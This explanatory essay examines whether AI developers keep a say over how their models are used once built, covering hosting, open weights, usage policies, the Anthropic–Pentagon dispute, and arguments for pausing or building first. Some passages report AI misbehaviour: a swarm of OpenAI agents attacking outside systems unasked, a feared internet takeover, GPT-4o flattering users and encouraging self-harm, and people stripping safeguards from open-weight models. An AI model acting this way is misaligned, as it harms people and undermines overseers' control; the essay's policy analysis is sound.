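# Do AI developers keep a say over how their technology is used once the capability exists?

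## What a developer's say over use consists of

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most developers supply their models to others, including consumers, software firms, hospitals and armies. A model that can summarise a contract can also sift intercepted messages, and one that can repair a security flaw can usually find one to exploit. Developers therefore publish rules on downstream use, meaning anything others do with a model. Those rules can meet strong resistance. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic, which makes Claude, to accept "all lawful uses" of its models or lose its government business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

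Such rules reflect a wider stance, "build now, govern use later". Its supporters think developers should build a powerful capability when they can, because its good uses are worth having and nobody can list the bad ones in advance. They expect usage policies, contracts, control of access and law to then keep the bad uses in check. How far these measures can do so depends a great deal on how the model reaches its users.

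### From the developer to the user

Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the developer's largest decision about use is who gets a copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models that anyone may download and alter. Most commercial products fall in between. They are hosted models, which run on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and users send requests and get answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Solaiman's gradient has no separate level for a copy installed on one customer's closed systems, an arrangement common in defence work.

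Hosting a model gives the developer much more control over how it is used. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares hosting to issuing a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The user gets the tool without the information needed to rebuild it, and the owner can cancel the card. Developers can't take back that information once they have shared it, and recipients can pass it on.

A developer's influence begins before anyone uses the model, when the developer removes some material from the training data and trains the model to refuse certain requests. The effects of both measures are built into the weights, so they apply wherever the model is run, though someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

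Developers also restrict use through contracts. A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, lists the uses a developer forbids or restricts. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. These bind users because developers write them into the terms of service or the licence that accompanies the weights. A model card, the information sheet that comes with a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but nobody can enforce it as a contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to direct customers and to people who use Claude through cloud providers, resellers or another firm's product. But Klyman found it unclear how far developers' private contracts with such partners change the public rules.

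The developer of a hosted model can also monitor how it is used. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company does this for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen each exchange and block what looks dangerous. To catch more misuse, Anthropic chose to have them block many requests that are probably innocent. It also analyses past traffic for patterns of misuse, and keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can do so.

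A developer that spots a violation can warn the user, slow the account down, suspend it or close it. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That number doesn't measure how much misuse the bans prevent, because Anthropic can ban an account for breaching any of its terms, including its rule on supported countries, and nobody has a count of the violations that went unnoticed.

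A developer can also withhold the next version or go to court, though both are slower. A Claude model on a Pentagon system cannot be updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model and supply it as a replacement. A developer with no control over an installed copy can therefore still refuse to supply its successor, which leaves the customer with an ageing model. To go to court, the developer needs a contract and evidence of a breach, and the use may be long over by the time a judge rules.

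### The right to object and the power to stop

These means fall into two kinds, which people often confuse in arguments about AI governance. Usage policies give the developer a right to object, meaning it may forbid a use, complain about it, end the contract or sue. A power to stop is the practical ability to end a use whether or not the user cooperates, and it comes mostly from running the computers the technology runs on.

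Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, draws a similar distinction between the scope of a restriction and its enforceability in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Her example is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. As written, the agreement gives OpenAI only a modest right to object, because it lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and the limits in the published text mostly restate existing law. Restating the law still helps OpenAI, because it could treat a violation of other people's constitutional rights as a breach of its own agreement, even though it generally could not sue over those rights directly.

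OpenAI may be able to block uses of its models that it has no contractual right to block. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the models stay in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates at its own discretion. Tillipman calls constraints of this kind "architectural, not merely contractual". She also points out that if the safeguards block a lawful use, whether the Pentagon can insist on it depends on unpublished parts of the contract. Until those terms are published, the public can't confirm that OpenAI has the control it believes it has.

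### Four senses of "the capability exists"

People who say that control slips away "once the capability exists" may have any of four situations in mind.

After staff have trained a model and know what it can do, but before any outsider can run it, the developer can still delay, restrict or delete it. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Mythos 5, which it gave to a small group of trusted partners. Mythos 5 shares an underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. The main dangers at this stage are theft and government demands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reported no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

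The capability may exist on a customer's systems, in which case that customer has a working copy and everyone else still needs the developer's permission. Rival companies may also have the capability. Then even perfect control over its own model can make little difference, because a user the developer turns away can buy the same help from a rival.

A developer can't recall copies of a model once people have downloaded its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI gave up that option with gpt-oss-120b when it released the weights, which are now downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single site.

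A capability does not always pass through these situations in order. Some developers publish weights on the day of release, and a company can find that a rival had the capability first. A capability can also pass through them quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a developer whose control depends on being the only supplier may keep that control for months rather than years.

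### Four questions to ask of any case

Four questions measure how much say a developer has over a particular use.

To have a say over how its technology is used, a developer has to be able to recognise what the user is doing. A log of requests is not enough for this, because the text of a request often leaves its purpose unclear.

*Can it stop the use?* A developer that can only protest, or sue later, cannot.

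A developer's say over use depends partly on whether the user can go elsewhere. If an equally good model is available without the restriction, the developer keeps its own product from being used for the restricted purpose but does little to prevent that use overall.

A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but it does not always decide when to do so, because governments can press it to supply a model or to withdraw one. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer that day. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the finding did not justify a recall. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

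### The same forbidden use, delivered three ways

Suppose someone has bought the phone location records of a million people in an American city and wants a model to attach names to them, pick out everyone who attended a certain protest and list whom they met afterwards. Anthropic's policy forbids tracking people without their consent, including by analysing data that somebody has already collected.

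On the public hosted service, requests pass through servers where Anthropic runs its monitoring. The model may refuse, a classifier may block the exchange, or a later review may lead to a ban. But a careful user will not describe the project. They will ask for code that joins two tables and then for code that groups coordinates by time, which a delivery firm might also request. So the developer sees only part of the project and can stop only what it recognises. The user can also go elsewhere with little trouble, since only 7 of the 30 policies that Klyman read in 2024 explicitly mentioned surveillance. And a government can compel the developer, as the June order showed.

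If a defence analyst uses Claude on the Pentagon's closed network, Anthropic still has the right to object to mass surveillance of Americans, which the terms for that network also forbade. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy there "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The company would learn of the project only if somebody told it, and could then complain, end the contract or hold back the next model. The analyst's department could turn to other suppliers, as the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, reminded Anthropic. Hegseth also said the government might use the Defense Production Act, which he said could force the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. If OpenAI's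 description of its cloud-only arrangement is accurate, Anthropic's weak position is mostly due to how it delivered the model and only partly due to the customer being an army.

A buyer who downloads a model's weights needs no account and runs the model on their own machines, so the developer receives no requests. Anyone who controls the machine can switch off separate filters, and Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A licence may forbid the buyer's project, but the developer would have to find out about the project before enforcing it. The buyer has no reason to go elsewhere. Compelling the developer to act would also achieve little. Hosting sites could take the files down, which would hinder casual users, but copies already made would keep working.

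### Rules about capability and rules about use

Law may fill gaps in a developer's own means of controlling use. A capability-based rule applies to a model or component because of what it can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. Since capability is hard to measure, lawmakers often rely on a technical stand-in. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) accepts this only as a last resort, because a stand-in can catch harmless uses and leave loopholes. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act singles out models with "systemic risk" mainly by their advanced capabilities, which it approximates by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them.

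A use-based rule applies to what someone does with a system, regardless of what else the system could do. Shevlane notes that several US cities have banned police from using facial recognition. Such a ban does not restrict the software itself.

"Build now, govern use later" depends heavily on rules about use. Some of these rules punish harm after it happens, while others require checks before anyone deploys a system. Dean Ball sees a place for both, but he illustrates the weakness of punishment after the fact in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police have 10,000 cases to pursue, and the developer of the model behind them may face no consequence.

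### What counts as erosion

A developer's control erodes when the developer has less of it than before because the capability exists. This can happen when a customer holds a copy, a rival sells an equivalent, the weights are public, or a government knows what the developer has and demands it. Anthropic cannot read prompts on the Pentagon's network, but this doesn't count as erosion because the company never could. Choosing to relax a rule doesn't count either. For example, Anthropic's policy allows it to tailor restrictions for government customers, and by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon already permitted offensive cyber operations.

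Concessions under pressure are harder to classify. During its talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. A useful test is whether the developer would have kept a term if no one else could have supplied the model. If so, competition reduced the developer's control, even though it signed the new terms freely. Companies seldom publish their reasons, so we often have to guess.

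A company that publishes its model's weights gives up control by choice, but it can also cause a competitor to lose some control without choosing to. If the published model is equivalent to the competitor's, customers the competitor had been refusing can download it instead.

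## The case for settling use before building

A developer can decide not to build a model without anyone else's cooperation. Once the model works, limits on its use depend partly on customers, rivals and governments. Some critics of "build now, govern use later" conclude that the decision to build is the last one a developer fully controls, so they want the conditions on use settled before the capability exists.

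### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Such changes are hard now that everyone can see it.

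Collingridge's best-known reason why a technology becomes harder to change is entrenchment. Other technologies grow up around it, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), highlight others that later writers have mostly neglected. Competing firms or states put their effort into improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. Experts who work for its backers tend to be too optimistic about it. Projects that need long lead times, a lot of capital and special infrastructure are slow to correct, as Collingridge found with nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He also described a "hedging circle", in which planners forecast high demand for electricity and build plants to meet it. Consumers then use the extra power, so the forecast looks right.

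Much of this applies to AI. Customers write software around particular models, and developers spend heavily on computing before they know how people will use the models. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, reports in *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. Investors who have paid that much for a capability will want the company to sell it.

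Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict how a technology would be used, so he did not recommend settling its uses in advance. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily, which he called corrigible. By that standard, a hosted model, which its developer can roll back, is much better than published weights. People who want to settle uses before building agree with him that a technology is hard to control once it is established, but they have to be more optimistic than he was about predicting its uses.

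### How a working model weakens its maker's hold

The argument about AI developers starts with who will want the capability once it works. Suppose a company is deciding whether to train a model that can track a million people through their phone records. Until the model exists, an army can't plan operations around it, and the company loses no existing sales by deciding not to train it.

A developer has less power to set conditions on use once a working model exists. Buyers have seen what it can do, so each refusal costs the developer money, and a buyer with an installed copy may no longer need the developer's help. Rivals learn that the capability is possible and can offer it without the conditions. States can threaten to end the developer's contracts or compel it by law. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to accept use for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios'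 *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A company that refused knew that any of the other three might agree.

Once the capability exists, each of these parties has the means to override the developer or a motive to try. Any conditions the developer adds then must survive their opposition, so according to this argument, the developer should set them before building.

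The weak point is the assumption that conditions set early will last. Anthropic's contract already ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons when the Pentagon demanded that it drop both limits. In the same month as that demand, Anthropic abandoned its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. PauseAI quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Because a developer can still drop a promise it made before building, the argument supports stronger measures: leaving the model unbuilt, leaving the dangerous skill out of it, or having a binding law in place first.

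The argument also overstates the importance of the decision to train. A developer can still delete a finished model if nobody else has a copy, so its last free decision may be whether to release the model. By then, though, it has paid for the training, and a government may know what it has built.

### Technologies that rules on use cannot contain

For some technologies, even a well-enforced rule on use might not be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

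Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Every country would outlaw it, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers. Halving that number might not save civilisation, since a few hundred attackers could be enough to wreck it.

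Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

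Bostrom considers dangers from states as well as from lone attackers. One example is a technology that lets a state launch a nuclear first strike and escape retaliation. Rules on its use would be weak because the governments that enforce them would be the ones tempted to break them.

Bostrom only partly supports settling use before building. He calls a general halt to technological development "exceedingly unpromising" and would rather slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. His general remedy is far stronger global governance and policing, which he illustrates with a society where everyone wears a camera and microphone monitored by software. If a black ball (a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it) is coming, not inventing it may be the only alternative to surveillance on that scale, which is a strong reason for early restraint.

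For lesser dangers, he suggests controlling access. A few closely watched firms could make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine to make it, much as a developer can host a model. His argument therefore applies to capabilities that a few people could use to cause a catastrophe and that nobody can keep from them. A model that tracks people through their phones could do great harm without meeting that description.

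### Who holds this view about AI

The best-known call to settle conditions before building is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy organisation, released on 22 October 2025. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta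 among the signers.

The signatories describe the demand in different ways. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, told the organisers that a technology as lethal as humanity "must not be unleashed" until its developers know it cannot escape human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The one-sentence statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how.

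Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that present methods give nobody a reliable way to choose a superintelligence's goals, so its developer would lose control to the system itself, whatever customers or governments did. If they are right, a usage policy for such a system is pointless, because its users would not control it either. Their argument depends on claims about how AI training works, so evidence about contracts and customers can do little to confirm or refute it.

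PauseAI credited Anthropic with holding to its two limits in the Pentagon dispute, but asked "why was this company allowed to build it in the first place?" It argued that private companies will not resist both market competition and government coercion, and called for binding regulation and eventually a global treaty.

Max Tegmark, another critic of the Pentagon's demand, instead asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) that basic rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy." Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* likewise recommends new legal restrictions on military activities that the public finds unacceptable. A country could pass such laws and still let developers build first. But the dispute does show that a contract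 can be a weak limit on use, at least when the technology runs on a network the developer can't see into.

### Asilomar

Advocates of early restraint often point to the biologists who paused their own research in the 1970s. Scientists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from tumour viruses. Researchers appear to have largely complied.

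In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to rule out a few of the most dangerous experiments.

The full pause lasted about seven months and had no legal force. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health replaced it with guidelines that bound the researchers it funded, and private companies followed them voluntarily. The agency relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

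Asilomar is a weak precedent for controlling how a technology is later used. It answers part of Collingridge's dilemma, because the scientists acted before anyone knew whether the danger was real. But they were deciding how to do the experiments safely, and they said little about what others might do with the results. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. During the same decade, the Soviet Union began a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make such weapons.

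The biologists also had advantages that AI developers lack. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that research is easier to restrain than products already in use. Public funders can attach conditions to grants, and the researchers often belong to a small community whose members can debate the risks among themselves. Private companies pay for most of the work on leading AI models, and a successful training run produces something close to a product. The article also warns against reading too much into the absence of a disaster, which may reflect good judgement or luck.

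### Can anyone foresee the uses?

If Collingridge was right about prediction, a developer that tries to settle uses in advance will forbid the wrong things. Croy replies that prediction comes in degrees. Someone in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Some uses of AI fit this pattern. Police forces and armies watched people long before they had AI, so a developer can expect them to want a model that makes surveillance cheaper.

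The same article, however, lists AI among the hardest technologies to manage. The risks of a versatile technology depend heavily on how people use it, and controls on the technology itself can easily miss the harm or block something useful. The data skills that help a stalker also help ordinary businesses, and a developer can't remove them without making the model less useful to both.

A developer can settle some uses in advance more easily than others. If a harmful skill is narrow, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the developer may be able to leave the relevant material out of training without making the model much less useful. Preventing surveillance this way would come close to not building a generally useful model at all, and few companies will give that up to prevent one use.

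### What one developer's restraint achieves

Kaplan's remark about competitors points to the other main objection, that a developer who holds back leaves the capability to someone less careful. Many of the atomic scientists had worked on the bomb because they feared a German one, and by 1945 some of them were pleading for restraint. Bostrom accepts that one actor's caution may do little when others have strong reasons to go ahead.

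The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on everyone, which, if governments could enforce it, would remove the advantage of building while others hold back. But if the prohibition needs laws in several countries, the decision shifts from developers to governments, and a developer's own choice not to build matters much less. Proposals to limit capability by law also have problems with enforcement.

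One company's restraint can still delay a capability's spread. Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, it matters when each one arrives and whether the protective ones come first. The length of the delay depends on how far ahead the company is. With open-weight models not far behind, a leading developer that refuses to build a capability may delay its spread by a few months, while a company in the middle of the field would barely delay it. That could be enough time to fix a known security flaw, but legislatures rarely pass a new law that quickly.

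## The case for building first and governing use afterwards

If refusing to build a model delays a capability by only a few months, a company might have more influence by building the model and deciding who gets it and on what terms. Leading developers defend their work partly on these grounds, arguing that a company with some of the most capable models learns things that outsiders can't and sets an example that rivals feel pressure to follow.

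### A seat at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people who fear AI might build it anyway. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers can't study them in small models. Some safety methods work only on large models. If large models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need them to prove it. Anthropic adds that renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because safety researchers need to retrain models and examine their inner workings.

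These reasons support doing research at the frontier, but they have little to do with controlling customers. The argument connects to how AI is used through what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

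The same could happen with limits on use. If refusing to sell a surveillance tool attracts staff and customers to a developer, its rivals have a reason to refuse too. A developer with the best model can also insist on conditions that customers would reject from an ordinary supplier. Amodei also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

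Amodei admits that a leading company, though better able to raise other companies' standards, also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic once tried to limit this effect. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research and began to deploy it only when the best public models had nearly caught up. By September 2026, Karpf had described Anthropic as winning the AI race and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

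The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that its "top" is still far too low. He also notes that Amodei thinks a company can lead by example from second place. If Amodei is right, a careful company has a good reason to stay near the frontier but a weaker reason to push it forward.

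### Structured access

A developer that sets terms needs a way to enforce them, and Shevlane argues that hosting the system provides one. He says people can misuse AI either by putting a system to a harmful use or by altering a safe system until it becomes harmful. A developer that restricts use therefore also has to prevent alteration and copying, or users will remove the restrictions.

Publishing only part of a system does not limit it to good uses, because instructions that tell a user enough for the good uses also tell them enough for the bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot built by Microsoft researchers. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

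Hosting avoids this problem, because the developer keeps the weights and can base its rules on who the user is and what they want to do. To prevent medical diagnosis, for example, it could screen customers instead of removing medicine from the training data. With GPT-3, an early language model, OpenAI approved some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could change these rules and block users who broke them.

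Hosting a model partly answers Collingridge's dilemma, because the developer can still change the model fairly easily even when millions of people use it. The developer therefore doesn't have to foresee every harm, as long as it notices harms in time.

Shevlane even suggests that developers could deny access to governments that want AI for political repression. But governments can pressure developers in ways that ordinary customers can't. He also calls controlling software on the user's own hardware "an uphill struggle", so his argument is much weaker for customers who insist on an installed copy. Even with a hosted model, a rival can collect its answers and train a new model on them. Developers can slow this copying by limiting how many requests each user makes.

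### What only use can teach

OpenAI's main argument is that developers learn how to make AI safe by releasing it. It practises "iterative deployment", releasing a series of more capable systems and learning from how people use each one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it thought developers had to practise by treating weak systems with great caution, as it did when it held back GPT-2, a text generator. It now expects steady progress, in which people learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

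If this is right, people who write all the restrictions before release will forbid abuses they imagine and miss some that actually happen. OpenAI still says it may limit some future models to trusted users, or share only the tools that a model develops.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports one part of this argument, that real use reveals problems testing misses. It describes a limited internal trial in which a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and then restored limited access. Because the failures appeared in internal use, the case is better evidence for a cautious trial than for a public launch.

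Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in a post about safety. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection matters because learning from use often means that somebody is harmed first, which society can tolerate with spam but not with engineered pandemics.

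The lessons also have to reach the people who write the rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. A developer can revise its own usage policy quickly, but a legislature may still be debating one model when the next arrives. The argument from knowledge is therefore stronger for developers' rules than for laws.

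### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour building first, but they expect much less from developers. They argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where attackers try to do harm.

Proponents of building first give the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password. The attacker might use AI to search social media, choose targets and write a convincing email to each. None of these tasks is harmful in itself, and a model that writes one email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. A developer must therefore either block many honest users or let some criminals through. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, whether or not the attacker used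 AI. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen people who order dangerous materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to focus on how AI is used, with exceptions such as requiring developers to disclose information. They say that rules written in advance work poorly for AI because its risks are hard to identify before deployment. They prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

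Their essay supports governing use later, but it weakens the case for having the developer do most of the governing. They accept that a model's safeguards can deter casual attackers. But they associate control by developers with a "nonproliferation" mindset, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, and they would usually place control as close to the user as possible. If they are right, a hospital's security may matter more than who leads in AI development.

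Downstream defences work best when someone other than the user can put them in place. A company can filter the phishing emails it receives, but people whose government is searching their phone records can't block the search themselves and depend on courts and legislators to restrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their essay, so it offers little help with the Pentagon's demands.

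In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they admit that resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government's record on it is "underwhelming".

### The promise Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models above a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Such a promise addresses the worry that a company whose strategy depends on staying at the frontier will never stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and Kaplan said this was because competitors were pressing ahead.

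Kaplan's reason fits the case for staying at the frontier, since a company that stops alone loses its influence while the others continue. It fits the race to the top much less well. Under that theory, Anthropic's pledge should have pressured its rivals to match it, but Kaplan's explanation suggests that they put more pressure on Anthropic.

Anthropic also sets itself public goals, which are less binding than a promise to stop. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example from the same month. The company aimed to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, and reported that it had finished in October 2026. The goal evidently led to real work, but it did not require Anthropic to stop training if the company fell short.

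Critics concluded that Anthropic could not be trusted to restrain itself. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). The organisers gave the February decision as one of their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

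The critics are right that a promise is worth little if a company can withdraw it when keeping it would hurt the business. But this promise was about training, and Anthropic's limits on customers aren't necessarily as weak. In the same month, Anthropic refused to give up its last two restrictions on the Pentagon. The reason may be that losing a customer, though painful, does less damage than stopping training, which could lose a company its place at the frontier.

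### Amodei's call for a brake

Amodei had long resisted calls for a pause. He writes that in 2023 nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Studying them was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two would be very valuable.

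Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

In November he proposed laws to slow development. Parekh (2026) describes their main provisions in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine it for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could then block a training run as well as a release if the model's capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. Parekh says this comes close to a licence to train.

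Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter wait may reflect how much time Anthropic thinks it can lose while its rivals are free to continue. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence about the financial cost of restraint.

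### How much the new position concedes

Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but the company could withdraw that promise too.

He has conceded, though, that people who want conditions settled before building are right about some dangers. Before a model has any customers, it can attack other systems during a test, or thieves can steal it. Usage policies can't prevent either, so the checks have to come before or during training. He has also accepted that a developer's word is not enough and that a public authority should be able to overrule the developer.

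The concession doesn't extend to surveillance, fraud and other harms that depend mainly on what customers do. Amodei would still let companies build models that could help with these, and restrict the uses afterwards. The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit development until its conditions were met, whereas Amodei's plan would let companies keep training more powerful models as long as their safeguards kept up.

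Other developers may not go even that far. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they did not specify a role for government or a way to enforce the limits.

### What the position predicts

If being at the frontier gives a developer a real say over how its technology is used, its restrictions should survive a dispute with a customer it badly wants to keep. Rivals should also adopt similar restrictions, because otherwise the customer can buy from them. Safety practices do seem to spread this way. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the access its employees have, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI chief executives signed, recommended similar steps. But a company doesn't lose a sale by letting in an evaluator, so limits on customers are a harder test.

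Developers that host their models should also find serious misuse and stop it before it does much harm. Counts of banned accounts can't show whether they do. If the argument from knowledge is correct, developers should improve their rules too, adding restrictions in response to observed abuse and removing old ones that blocked harmless work.

Finally, a developer's lead has to last long enough for its restrictions to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced models by a few months at most. That can be long enough to help fix security flaws, which is part of the case for giving a model such as Mythos 5 to trusted partners first, but a legislature would usually need longer to regulate surveillance.

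## The case that governments or users should decide, not developers

Some people think developers should never have had control over how their technology is used, whereas those who want limits settled before building and those who want to build first both treat the loss of that control as a problem. Some critics of developer control would leave decisions about use to elected governments, and some want legislatures to write the limits into law. Defenders of open-source software would leave the decision to whoever uses the technology.

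### Who answers for the use of force

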